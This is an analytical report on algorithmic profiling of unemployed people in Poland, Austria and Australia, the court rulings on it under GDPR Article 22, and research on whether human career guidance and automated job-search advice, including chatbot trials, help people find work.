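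The ombudsman won the part of the challenge about personal data. Parliament had let the minister decide by regulation which kinds of data offices could use for profiling, but the constitution required the statute to list them. The Tribunal struck down the provision that gave the minister this power, but kept it in force for 12 months after the judgment was published.

Parliament could have used those months to put the list into the statute, and profiling might then have continued with much the same questions and points, but the government withdrew profiling in 2019. According to GISWatch, an official evaluation that year found that 44% of job-centre staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work. This may have made it easier to give up.

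### The gap between Polish law and the code

The Tribunal also noticed that the questionnaire did not match the factors listed in the regulation, but it objected mainly because a questionnaire is not a law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the law and the algorithm in detail and found differences that would have remained even if parliament had moved the list of factors into the statute.

The statute required offices to choose a profile that suited the person's needs. The regulation named 15 factors to consider, without weights or thresholds, and the courts later took this to mean that offices should judge each case individually. The algorithm replaced this judgement with fixed answers and points. One legal factor was a person's readiness to adapt to the requirements of the labour market. Jobseekers could show this on the form by offering to work without a contract, although Polish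 labour law requires a written one. They could also offer to move house, work abroad or commute for longer than the law could oblige them to. A jobseeker willing to do only what the law required could therefore seem less employable than one willing to work illegally.

The law also did not specify how many people should be in each profile. The ministry decided this without telling parliament or the public. It tested versions of the formula on pilot data, looking for one that would put about 20% of jobseekers in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It did no statistical analysis of what jobseekers needed. Later it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. If the formula met the new target, about five in every 100 jobseekers would leave the third profile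 and gain access to the regular programmes, even though their circumstances had not changed.

The ministry faced a shortage of places. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people in Poland took part in any programme, while about 90% belonged to a group with legal priority, so local offices had largely chosen for themselves whom to help. The ministry had no direct authority over these offices, which belonged to local government, but it controlled their profiling software. It built its own way of sharing out the places into the formula instead of asking parliament to debate the question, and presented the result as a measure of each person's employability.

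Legal scholars have worried that programmers and statisticians gain unaccountable power when governments turn laws into software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that in Poland, officials in the ministry and the employment service made many of the important choices, most of them before parliament passed the statute in March 2014. The instructions given to the programmers departed from the law, so an audit that checked only whether the programmers had followed them could have missed the problem.

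### Austria's ban and the first appeal

Austria's data protection authority began a review of the AMS model on its own initiative in March 2020. On 16 August it banned AMS from using the model, effective January 2021, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority argued that a score creates new information about a person, so the law had to authorise profiling expressly and not just describe the agency's tasks. It also considered the score an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

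Article 22 forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ban applies whether or not the person objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, they explicitly consent, or a law allows the decision and protects their rights. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to ask for a human to intervene, put their own case and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that a law allowing such decisions must guarantee the same rights.

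AMS answered that its advisers made the decisions. The authority accepted that the internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that the guidelines did not legally bind AMS and that some advisers might still rely on the score alone.

In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS and lifted the ban. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had warned that short appointments would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely. The court did not examine this warning, saying that how AMS would prevent misuse of the model was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful. This distinction is unconvincing for a tool meant to inform decisions, because its effect on jobseekers depends on how advisers use it.

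### A credit score changes the test

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected such a narrow reading of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. In this case, banks refused nearly every applicant whose score was too low. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract.

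The Court wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a rejected applicant could ask the bank to explain, but the bank usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but could reply that it had made no decision. Jobseekers could face the same problem if an adviser said a decision was based on the score and the model's developers said the adviser was responsible for it.

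Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied this test to AMS. Each side won part of the case. AMS won on the legal basis for using the data. The judges held that the law had to describe the agency's task clearly, but did not have to mention profiling. They classed advice to jobseekers as a service rather than an exercise of state power, so a stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. AMS could also use health data, because helping people into work was a substantial public interest and the model used only health problems that limited the work a person could do.

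The data protection authority won on Article 22. Giving advisers the final say did not settle whether the score was an automated decision, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The judges accepted that training and guidelines might show that a jobseeker's group didn't depend on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give it, so the judges sent the case back. They added that if the score was an automated decision, nothing in the statute governing AMS would permit it, and the lower court would have to determine whether another legal rule did.

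The judges therefore did not find the model either lawful or unlawful. The whole dispute went as follows:

| | Was there a legal basis for using the data? | Was the score an automated decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, August 2020 | No | Yes | Ban from January 2021 |
| Federal Administrative Court, December 2020 | Yes | No | Ban lifted |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof, December 2023 | Yes | Possibly, but facts were missing | Case sent back |
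| Federal Administrative Court, September 2025 | Yes | No | Ban lifted again |

### Safeguards on paper

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of AMS, this time after looking at how advisers were supposed to use the score. The trade news site PPC Land describes the safeguards the court relied on. Advisers had to interview jobseekers before assessing them, and AMS had trained them to look for things the model ignored, such as debt. Advisers could correct the score, and had to if their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite a correction. They could also see a detailed explanation of each result, and each regional office had someone who could check results that seemed implausible.

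AMS also tracked how often advisers corrected scores, so that managers could step in if an adviser was routinely accepting them. If a jobseeker disagreed with the assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The data protection authority cited expert reports of automation bias. The court found no signs that AMS advisers would treat the score as decisive, given their instructions and the checks on them.

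The court had some reason to expect better oversight than in Poland, where counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. AMS planned to look for advisers who made too few changes, which would at least not discourage corrections. But most of the safeguards concern what advisers could do or had been told to do. Polish counsellors could also change profiles but rarely did, partly because they had so little time, so the authority's earlier point about short appointments is still valid.

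AMS could have tested whether the score was decisive by asking advisers, as Fribourg did, to record their own assessment before they saw the score. If many had then switched to the model's group, it probably was.

PPC Land also reports that people in group C, who had low scores, could use 90% to 95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised courses. The exclusion was therefore narrower than some critics implied. But access to the other measures does little for someone who needs one of those courses, such as a former welder who has to change occupation because of a back injury.

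### A victory without a system

AMS won the case too late to use its model. The ban had also covered storing and processing the data, so AMS deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, before the first appeal succeeded. Johannes Kopf of AMS put the loss at about €2.5 million of development work, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. He said AMS would not revive the model, and that a new one would probably use AI instead of regression.

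Eurofound describes the 2025 ruling as supporting the system's continued use, but the system had already been deleted. The data protection authority therefore got the result it wanted despite losing the case. The deletion presumably also removed pilot records that could have shown how often advisers followed the score, so the courts spent five years considering how advisers were likely to behave with a model they never had to use.

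### Automatic cancellations in Australia

Australia's worst recent failure of automation in this field occurred in a separate system that enforces the conditions on jobseekers' benefits, and it did not involve a prediction. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that this system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly 1,000 people between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments without this step.

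As in Poland, the software followed a different rule from the one in the law. The harm came from what the software did automatically after someone failed to meet a requirement, so a better risk score would not have helped. If someone missed appointments because she was in hospital, an official needed to find that out before her payments stopped, since correcting the decision later might restore her benefit but not a home she had lost in the meantime.

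The Australian cancellations would have been a much easier case under Article 22 than the Austrian score, because they were automatic and there was no question of how strongly an official relied on the computer. An EU country could allow such cancellations only under one of the article's exceptions, most likely a law with proper safeguards. Australia's parliament had already required human judgement, but the government had failed to put that requirement into practice.

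### The faults that courts left alone

The Polish and Austrian courts dealt with the legal basis for profiling and, in Austria, with how much of the decision a human made. They did not decide whether the models were accurate enough. Judges in Austria knew that the AMS model left out important facts about jobseekers, but they saw it as the advisers' job to take those facts into account. No court asked whether a score should drop so sharply on someone's fiftieth birthday, or whether the courses closed to people in group C would have helped them.

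These cases also largely left out discrimination, although the coefficient for women had caused much of the public anger in Austria. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) identifies risks in the Austrian case to transparency and fair procedure as well as data protection. A court deciding a data protection dispute would not necessarily consider all of a model's faults, so the 2025 ruling is not evidence that the AMS model was fair or useful.

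Article 22 could have brought the courts closer to examining accuracy. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a law permitting automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to reduce and correct errors. But AMS successfully argued that its advisers made the decisions, so it did not need such a law. Although its other data protection duties still applied, its case depended on the advisers' role rather than the score's quality. This is a weakness in the legal test, because advisers who rely even partly on a score are likely to make worse decisions if it is wrong.

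The Polish lawsuit over access to the formula did more to expose bad predictions than the constitutional case. Neither case led to a ruling on accuracy, but researchers obtained the questions and the points used for scoring through the lawsuit, and used them to show how badly the ministry had designed the form.

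## What does career guidance by people achieve?

Career guidance can make people more certain about which occupation they want, more confident, or more active in looking for work. It can also help them find a job, earn more or stay in the job longer. Studies of career guidance have mostly measured certainty and confidence, often in students. The evidence on jobs comes mainly from separate research on job-search courses and on meetings with caseworkers.

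### Confidence, effort and employment

Researchers measure certainty and confidence with questionnaires in which people rate how decided they are about a career, or how sure they are that they could choose one and carry out a plan. Employment and earnings take longer to measure, but they don't depend on how people feel about the guidance.

Someone can do better on the questionnaires without being any closer to a job. Suppose that counselling leaves a redundant shop manager certain that she wants to be a museum curator and confident that she will become one. If her region has two such vacancies a year and she stops applying for shop jobs, she may be out of work for longer than she would have been without counselling. Another jobseeker might be better off if a counsellor makes him less certain by telling him that his chosen trade is shrinking. Many unemployed people are also already confident,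 like the jobseekers in the German comparison of predictions, who overestimated their chances of finding work.

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide, because people can like their adviser and still not find work. The Career Development Institute, the professional body for careers advisers, says satisfaction rates among users of Britain's National Careers Service were above 95%.

Search effort is closer to employment, though the link is weak. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Van Hooft, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of only 0.19 between how intensively people searched and whether they found work. Differences in effort accounted for less than 4% of the variation in who got a job. Someone can send 40 applications a week for jobs she has no chance of getting. Searching harder did not predict a better job either.

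### Help with choosing a career

Meta-analyses of career guidance report an effect size:

effect size = (average score with guidance − average score without it) / standard deviation

Whiston, Rossier and Hernandez Barón review the main results in *Evidence Based Practice in Career and Workforce Development Interventions*. The most influential come from Brown and Ryan Krane, who in 2000 combined 62 studies with 7,725 participants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person who had guidance scored higher than about 63% of those who did not. Two earlier meta-analyses found effects of 0.30 and 0.48 when they gave larger studies more weight.

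These are effects on questionnaire scores, and the effect on employment could be much smaller. If guidance also raised search effort by 0.34 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of 0.19 between effort and employment were causal, employment would rise by 0.34 × 0.19, or about 0.065 standard deviations. That is about 3 percentage points if half of jobseekers would find work anyway.

Brown and Ryan Krane also identified five "critical ingredients" that went with larger effects:

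- written exercises, such as setting down goals and comparing occupations
- individual feedback on a person's goals and test results
- up-to-date information about occupations and what they require
- examples of people who have made similar choices successfully
- help in finding family, friends or others who will support the plan

| Critical ingredients included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
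| One | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.61 |
| Three | 0.99 |

In 2003, Brown and other colleagues tested whether programmes do better simply by including more activities. They looked at random combinations of other ingredients and found no similar rise in effect. But the five ingredients were not randomly assigned, so the programmes that included three of them may also have had better counsellors or keener participants. A weak service that added three might therefore not raise its effect from 0.22 to 0.99.

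In one meta-analysis, career guidance had the largest effects when people had four or five sessions, although another found no link between the number of sessions and the effect. Britain's new in-house careers service would struggle to provide even four sessions per person. With about 600 people a year for each adviser, that would mean about 11 sessions every working day.

*Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) repeated and extended this work and found the largest effects on people's confidence in making career decisions, which is quite different from finding a job.

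A 2003 meta-analysis by Whiston and two colleagues compared formats of career guidance. Guidance without a counsellor was significantly less effective than any other kind, while individual counselling was no better than a class. Computer guidance systems worked significantly better when people also had counselling. This may be partly because people use such systems poorly. A 2006 study found that about 60% of students did not take full advantage of them. Systems of that period could not discuss a person's situation in ordinary language, so the comparison doesn't settle how well a chatbot would do.

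### Mostly students, mostly questionnaires

Whiston and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research concerns college students and that few studies measured behaviour, such as whether people got a job. They add that many people living in poverty don't have the luxury of choosing a career. A student may lose little by spending six months deciding between law and teaching, but an unemployed cleaner with rent due may need to take the first job that fits around her children's school hours.

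Follow-ups are uncommon. In one study of French adults, the effect fell from 0.62 just after counselling to 0.44 six months later. In Switzerland, 64% of people who had individual counselling had carried out their career plans within a year, but that figure doesn't show how many would have done so without counselling.

Newer reviews have not filled the gap. *Unlocking career potential* (2025) found only 20 recent studies of adult career programmes that met its criteria. The programmes varied in effectiveness, and the review called for consistent measures of outcomes. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) combined 14 studies with 1,721 participants, but it too covered psychological outcomes, and some of the studies were "pre-experimental", which usually means they had no control group. The meta-analyses therefore give good reason to think that guidance helps people, especially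 students, feel clearer about a career, but they provide very little evidence on whether it gets unemployed adults into work.

### Courses in looking for work

Research on job-search programmes is more useful here because it measures employment. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined the results of experiments or similar comparisons covering 47 programmes. Participants' odds of getting a job were 2.67 times those of the control group.

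Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the control group found work, their odds would be 1. Odds of 2.67 for participants would mean that 73% of them found work, making them about one and a half times as likely to do so as the control group. The Career Development Institute described the result as "2.67 more likely", which greatly exaggerates it.

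Programmes did better if they taught search skills and self-presentation, built confidence, encouraged people to take the initiative, had them set goals, or helped them find social support. But they raised employment only when they worked on both skills and motivation. A class on interview technique may do little for someone who has stopped applying, and someone whose CV omits her qualifications may need more than encouragement. The programmes worked less well for the long-term unemployed than for people who had recently lost their jobs, and better for jobseekers with special needs than for jobseekers in general.

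The best-tested example is JOBS, a five-session group course developed in Michigan. Two trainers follow a manual, and participants practise looking for work and prepare for rejections. The course also aims to raise their confidence. In randomised trials, people assigned to the course had higher earnings than the control group, and after two years more of them were in work and they had fewer symptoms of depression. A Finnish version also increased stable employment after six months.

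A large public service probably can't expect an odds ratio as high as 2.67. Some of the 47 evaluations did not assign people at random, so the participants may already have been more motivated, and studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In *A Randomized Experiment on Improving Job Search Skills of Older Unemployed Workers*, De Groot and van der Klaauw (2026) report a trial, with about 50,000 people, of a course on using social networks to find work. Taking part raised exits from unemployment insurance by 4.4 percentage points. If half of the control group had left, an odds ratio of 2.67 would mean a gain of 23 points. Even so, the course saved about €715 in benefits per participant and cost €470, and participants made up for the lost benefits with higher earnings.

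Results for young people are less encouraging. Youth Futures Foundation's *Job search assistance*, updated in August 2026, concludes that such help has limited effects on their longer-term employment. In a French trial from 2011 to 2013, a two-year programme got young people to attend more meetings with their caseworkers, but one and two years later they were no more likely to be in work than the control group (Hervelin and Villedieu, 2023).

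### What one lost meeting costs

It is hard to judge the value of caseworker meetings by comparing people who had many with people who had few, because caseworkers may see struggling clients more often. Schiprowski (2020), in *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected absences among Swiss caseworkers. If a caseworker falls ill for two weeks, it is largely a matter of luck which of her clients miss a meeting.

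The records covered 379,358 people who became unemployed between 2010 and 2012, and 2,250 caseworkers. Schiprowski counted a caseworker as absent on days when none of their scheduled meetings took place. She then compared clients of the same caseworker who had registered at different times. When a caseworker was absent for more than a week, jobseekers had an average of 0.47 fewer meetings with their own caseworker and stayed unemployed for 5.5 days longer. That is almost 12 extra days for each lost meeting, or 5% of the average period of unemployment. Absences that came too late to affect the outcome made no difference, as expected if the method works.

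Twelve days is a large effect for a meeting that lasts 40 minutes on average. It may understate the value of a meeting, since colleagues stepped in for about half of the meetings that caseworkers cancelled. But some people may have felt let down by the cancellation, which might not happen if a service planned fewer meetings.

The effect of a meeting also varies widely between caseworkers. Schiprowski ranked caseworkers within each office by how quickly their other clients left unemployment. Losing a meeting with someone in the better half lengthened unemployment by about 30 days, or 13%, while there was no detectable effect for the other half. Clients of the lower-ranked caseworkers often saw a replacement who was, on average, better at the job, so the result doesn't show that those caseworkers were useless. The better caseworkers' choice of training programmes did not explain their success,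 so it probably came from how they dealt with people. Results also depended on the trainer in the trial by de Groot and van der Klaauw. A service that adds meetings without checking who gives them could therefore shorten unemployment by much less than 12 days per meeting.

### Support, checks and threats

A caseworker can shorten someone's unemployment with good advice, such as suggesting a vacancy or explaining how to describe a gap in a CV. But the caseworker also monitors the search, which may prompt a jobseeker to send off applications just before a meeting. The threat of a sanction can work before any meeting takes place, as it did with the letters in Kentucky.

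Schiprowski's study can't separate the effect of advice from that of monitoring. Swiss jobseekers had to attend their meetings or risk losing benefit, so when a meeting was cancelled, they missed both the advice and the check on their search. She cites earlier work in which "tough" caseworkers were more successful, which suggests that pressure plays some part. But a Dutch trial found no impact from a programme that was closer to monitoring than to counselling.

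Reviews also often combine the effects of support and sanctions. The World Economic Forum (2016) criticised one of the best-known meta-analyses for putting job-search assistance and sanctions in a single category, which makes it unclear what produced the successes. A voluntary adviser with no power over benefits, whether a person or a chatbot, can provide only support, so it would be wrong to expect the full effect of a compulsory meeting.

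Pressure may also lead people to different jobs than support does. A claimant who fears a sanction might take a temporary job and soon be unemployed again. In Switzerland, a caseworker's absence had no effect on average on whether people returned to unemployment within a year of leaving it. But among people who had left unemployment within a year, losing time with a good caseworker raised the chance of returning by 1.2 percentage points. That result was of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the best caseworkers did more than hurry people into any job.

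### Jobs gained at someone else's expense

Even a well-run randomised trial can make guidance look better than it is, because of what economists call displacement. Suppose an employer with one vacancy would have hired Anna, but coaching helps Ben to get the job instead. If Ben is in the treatment group and Anna is in the control group, the treatment group gains a job and the control group loses one, although the total number of jobs has not changed.

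*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a French experiment designed to detect displacement in 235 local labour markets, arranged in 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the researchers used a lottery to set the share of eligible jobseekers each area would offer intensive counselling (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all). They used a second lottery to choose the individuals. They could then compare jobseekers without an offer in the areas with counselling to similar people in areas where nobody had it. If the people without an offer did worse where others received counselling, displacement was the likely reason.

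Those eligible were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. Private agencies gave them a dedicated adviser, whom they were supposed to meet every week. The agencies received most of their fee only if the person found a job with a contract of at least six months and stayed in work. Taking part was voluntary, and about 43% of those who were unemployed and received an offer enrolled. These were the results after eight months:

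| Comparison among people unemployed at the start | Difference in the share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| Offered counselling, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Not offered counselling, compared with people in areas without it | −2.1 points |
| Offered counselling, compared with people in areas without it | about +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the gain in the first row, most of which seems to have come from harm to the control group. In areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, people who weren't offered help while others nearby were were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than people in similar areas where nobody was offered it. This fits the study's economic model, in which better job search mainly changes who gets hired when vacancies are scarce, but may lead employers to hire more people when the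 economy is strong.

Crépon and colleagues also estimated that for every 1,000 participants, 36 more had a stable job than in areas without the programme, but about 48 other people missed out on one. A net loss is far from certain, because the margin of error includes zero. By twelve months the gains had disappeared, and there was no significant effect on wages at any point. The programme seems to have helped some people find work a few months sooner while others waited longer.

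The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for the early gains. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women. It also did not clearly grow as more people received offers, perhaps because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers. Moving from a 25% to a 75% offer rate therefore changed the share of all young jobseekers with an offer by just 9.5 percentage points (0.19 × 50), a small difference to detect. One other study found no significant displacement from Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people, while another found signs of a substantial effect in Denmark.

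Displacement would matter more for advice that reaches every jobseeker, since better applications don't create vacancies in a recession. But advice can still be worthwhile if it helps the people who would otherwise wait longest for a job. If a man who has been out of work for two years gets a job that a recent graduate would otherwise have had, the graduate may well find another within weeks. The French programme may have done the reverse, because it helped graduates, who may have taken jobs that less educated people also wanted. Crépon and colleagues had no data on the less educated jobseekers.

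## Does automated job-search advice help people find work?

Software can advise every jobseeker at very little extra cost, which no employment service could afford to do with counsellors. In trials, automated advice has often changed which jobs people look at and apply for, but it has done much less to get them into work. The largest trial found no effect on employment. The best overall result came from a short message to discouraged jobseekers in France, which raised employment by about two percentage points. Two trials of career chatbots measured people's plans and progress, but not whether they found a job.

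### Suggesting other occupations

People who lose a job often look for another in the same occupation. That works well for a nurse but less well for a travel agent whose trade is shrinking. Researchers have therefore tested software that suggests occupations a jobseeker may not have considered.

In Edinburgh, 300 jobseekers searched for work online for 12 weeks, starting with an ordinary keyword search engine. After four weeks, researchers offered half of them a new tool that also listed occupations that people with similar skills had moved into and showed local demand for them. The people with the new tool got 44% more job interviews, according to DDI's *Digital career advisor boosts prospects for jobless, study suggests*, a university news item. Among them, those who had been searching narrowly got twice as many interviews as similar people with the ordinary search engine. The long-term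 unemployed also did particularly well.

More interviews do not necessarily lead to more jobs. Employers may be less likely to hire interviewees who are new to the occupation. The trial was also too small to have much chance of detecting a difference in jobs. Suppose that each person in the comparison group had one interview and that one interview in ten led to a job. Then 44% more interviews would mean about 22 jobs instead of 15 among 150 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

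Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, measured employment. Their trial enrolled 1,264 registered unemployed people in the Swiss canton of Zurich between September 2022 and June 2023. Everyone could use a job-search site the researchers built. The control group chose an occupation and saw the vacancies in it. One treatment group also saw the ten occupations closest to their previous job. Another treatment group saw ten occupations based on both their previous job and a test of twelve skills and traits, such as reading comprehension, memory and tolerance of stress.

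The site ranked occupations by their distance from the jobseeker:

distance = ½ × (gap on the twelve skills) + ½ × (average gap on nine other sets of characteristics)

For the experience-based list, both halves compared the occupation with the person's previous job. The skills-based list used the person's test results in the first half but still used the previous job in the second, so it also favoured jobs like the old one. This is a drawback for someone whose old job never suited them.

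Both lists led people to look at a slightly wider range of occupations, though not at more vacancies. Over the next eight months, the control group was unemployed for an average of 5.6 months. The two treatment groups averaged five or six days less, but neither difference was statistically significant. For the skills-based list, the result is compatible with anything from about two and a half weeks less unemployment to six days more.

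The skills-based list seemed to cut unemployment by 1.4 months among people who had spent less than four years in a job that suited their skills poorly. This makes sense, because they had little experience to lose by changing occupation. But the group contained only 112 people, divided between the three arms of the trial. Bächli and colleagues calculate that they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of this size, and effects detected in such a weak trial tend to be exaggerated. Another small group, of 78 people, spent 1.4 months longer unemployed with the experience-based list, although that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An employment service would need a much larger trial before using either result to decide who should get which list.

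### A digital coach for 200,000 people

Bob Emploi, a French website built by a non-profit, gives jobseekers personalised advice and coaching. It was meant to do some of the work of a human counsellor. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, studied its effects on 212,277 people.

Ben Dhia and colleagues chose 56.3% of the people at random and encouraged them to use the website, because researchers can't easily make people use a site or stop a comparison group from finding it. The encouragement raised use of the site by 27 percentage points. In this kind of trial, called an encouragement design, researchers compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they did not, whether or not they used the site. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who sign up for a job-search site are probably already more motivated.

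The comparison understates the effect of using the site, because most people's behaviour did not change. Dividing by the increase in use corrects for this:

effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use

If 50.54% of the encouraged group and 50% of the others found work, the 0.54-point difference would imply that using the site raised employment by 2 points (0.54 / 0.27). This assumes that the encouragement affected employment only by getting people to use the site. But an email could also remind someone to look for work, much as the letters in Kentucky prompted people to leave benefits before they had received any help.

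The result also applies only to people who used the site because they were encouraged to. It does not cover the keenest jobseekers, who would have found the site anyway, or people who ignored the encouragement, who may include the most discouraged.

Ben Dhia and colleagues found no improvement in any employment outcome over 18 months, either overall or in any subgroup. Users felt more supported, changed their search methods a little and made slightly more use of the ordinary employment service. But they did not spend more time searching or consider a wider range of occupations, and their wellbeing did not improve. As with human guidance, feeling supported was a poor predictor of finding work.

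If about half of the people in each group found work, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.4 percentage points either way, or 1.6 points after dividing by the increase in use. The trial was therefore large enough that it would probably have detected a gain of three points among those users, but it could have missed a gain of one point.

Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that digital coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations. That seems plausible, since people who get only general advice still have to find vacancies themselves. But the designers of such a service would have to decide what makes a job worth recommending.

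### The job a person wants and the job they can get

A list of recommended jobs can favour the ones a person would like most or the ones they are most likely to get, and these lists turn out to be very different. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs for jobseekers in one French region. One looked for vacancies that matched people's skills and what they had said they wanted, including occupation, pay and distance from home. The other used machine learning on records of past hires to find vacancies where the person had a good chance of getting the job.

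On average, the vacancy where a jobseeker had the best chance of being hired ranked 2,027th on the list based on preferences. The vacancy that best fitted a person's preferences ranked 4,403rd on the list based on hiring chances. An application for a typical job from the preference list had about a 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for a typical job from the hiring-chances list.

According to Bied and colleagues, a good recommendation has to combine the two. In their model, the expected gain from applying for a job is:

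expected gain = p × V − (1 − p) × R − k

Here p is the chance that the application succeeds, V is how much better the job would be than continuing to search, R is the distress a rejection causes, and k is the effort of applying. In an invented example, a former travel agent is considering three vacancies, with k = 1 and R = 0.5 for each.

| Vacancy | Value of the job (V) | Chance of success (p) | Expected gain |
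|---|---|---|---|
| Festival organiser | 100 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Hotel receptionist | 70 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Call-centre agent | 40 | 6% | 0.9 |

The hotel job is the best one to apply for, even though she wants the festival job most and is most likely to get the call-centre job. If she took rejection harder, losing 2 units each time, only the hotel job would still be worth applying for. Advice to send off many hopeful applications could therefore do more harm to a discouraged person than to a more resilient one.

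Bied and colleagues tested this idea by emailing jobseekers lists of ten vacancies. In March 2022, 18,947 people opened a list from one of five programs, chosen at random. A list based on both preferences and hiring chances got the highest ratings, and about 15% more clicks than the list based on preferences alone. In a June 2023 test with 30,973 people, two newer programs that also learned from past applications led to about twice as many applications as the preference list.

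These experiments show how to make a better list, but not whether any list helps people find work. Everyone received recommendations, so there was no comparison group without them. Hires were also very rare, with only three from the recommendations in the first experiment. Even with the best programs, people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they were shown.

A chatbot that asks people what they enjoy and then suggests matching careers does much the same thing as the preference list. To do better, it would need data on how often people with similar backgrounds get the jobs it suggests, which it can't get from the conversation alone.

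### Who needs to look more widely?

Suggesting other occupations makes sense if people are searching too narrowly. But many have a different problem, according to *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, which reports a randomised trial with 52,465 people registered with the French employment service in October 2023.

The researchers used a model fitted to earlier surveys to predict how far each person's expectations differed from their real chances, and classed about a third of people as "pessimists" and the rest as "optimists". The label "pessimist" is a little unfair, because this group's expectations were nearly right. In the control group, pessimists put their chance of finding work within three months at 16% on average, and 19% of them found it. Optimists put theirs at 59%, and 31% found work. Pessimists did, however, search for about two hours a week less than optimists and were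 willing to accept slightly lower pay.

At the end of an online survey, some people in each group saw a message naming four occupations close to the one they wanted. Other pessimists instead saw a motivational message, which said that half of jobseekers spend at least ten hours a week looking for work and encouraged them to search more and aim for better-paid jobs in the same occupation. People who would accept lower pay than most comparable jobseekers also got a target wage. The main results include everyone in the trial, even those who declined to see a message.

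| | Pessimists, other occupations | Pessimists, motivational message | Optimists, other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly search time | No clear change | +0.9 hours | – |
| Applications for advertised jobs | No clear change | No clear change | +11% |
| Found work within 12 months | +1.8 points | +2.2 points | No clear change |

The data on applications made after people received a list of suggested occupations cover those who had recently applied for jobs through the service's website. Optimists in this group applied for more jobs, especially in the suggested occupations, but optimists as a whole were no more likely to find work. Pessimists did not apply for more jobs in the suggested occupations. They were already making slightly more applications outside their preferred occupation than optimists were, so advice to look more widely was unnecessary for many of them.

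The motivational message worked largely as intended. The increase in search time came from people who had been searching for less than ten hours a week, although only about a quarter of participants gave usable answers to the follow-up survey. In the control group, 41% of pessimists found work within a year, so a rise of 2.2 points is small, but it is a good result for a message that takes a minute to read. Only 63% of the pessimists offered a message agreed to see it, so the gain among those who did was probably about 3.5 points.

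The trial gives weaker support to the idea that advice works better when it fits the person's problem. Among pessimists, the list of occupations did almost as well as the motivational message designed for them. The list had the unplanned effect of leading them to approach more employers directly, without waiting for a vacancy. The researchers argue that the motivational message led to better jobs. Among people who had been willing to accept low pay, those who found work after seeing the message were 5.3 percentage points more likely to earn more than their original minimum, but this result is borderline significant. No optimists saw the motivational message, so the trial can't show that it would have been wrong for them.

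Encouraging people to hold out for better pay also has risks. The researchers cite a German trial in which information about typical wages raised the pay people wanted and slowed their return to work. The French message avoided some of this risk by giving a target wage only to people who were asking for less than comparable jobseekers. A general chatbot that told everyone to "know your worth" would lack that protection.

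### Thinking about a career with a chatbot

Unlike a fixed message or a ranked list, a chatbot could tell these problems apart by asking people about their search. But in two recent trials, people who talked to a chatbot did no better on the main measures than people who answered similar questions on a form.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes an American trial that Soh and colleagues ran in 2025. Young adults spent four days on career exercises, in which they chose a goal, found a way round an obstacle, planned three steps and imagined their future. A randomly chosen group did the exercises in conversation with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. The researchers first ran the trial with 165 students, and then with a national sample of 277 people, of whom 224 completed it.

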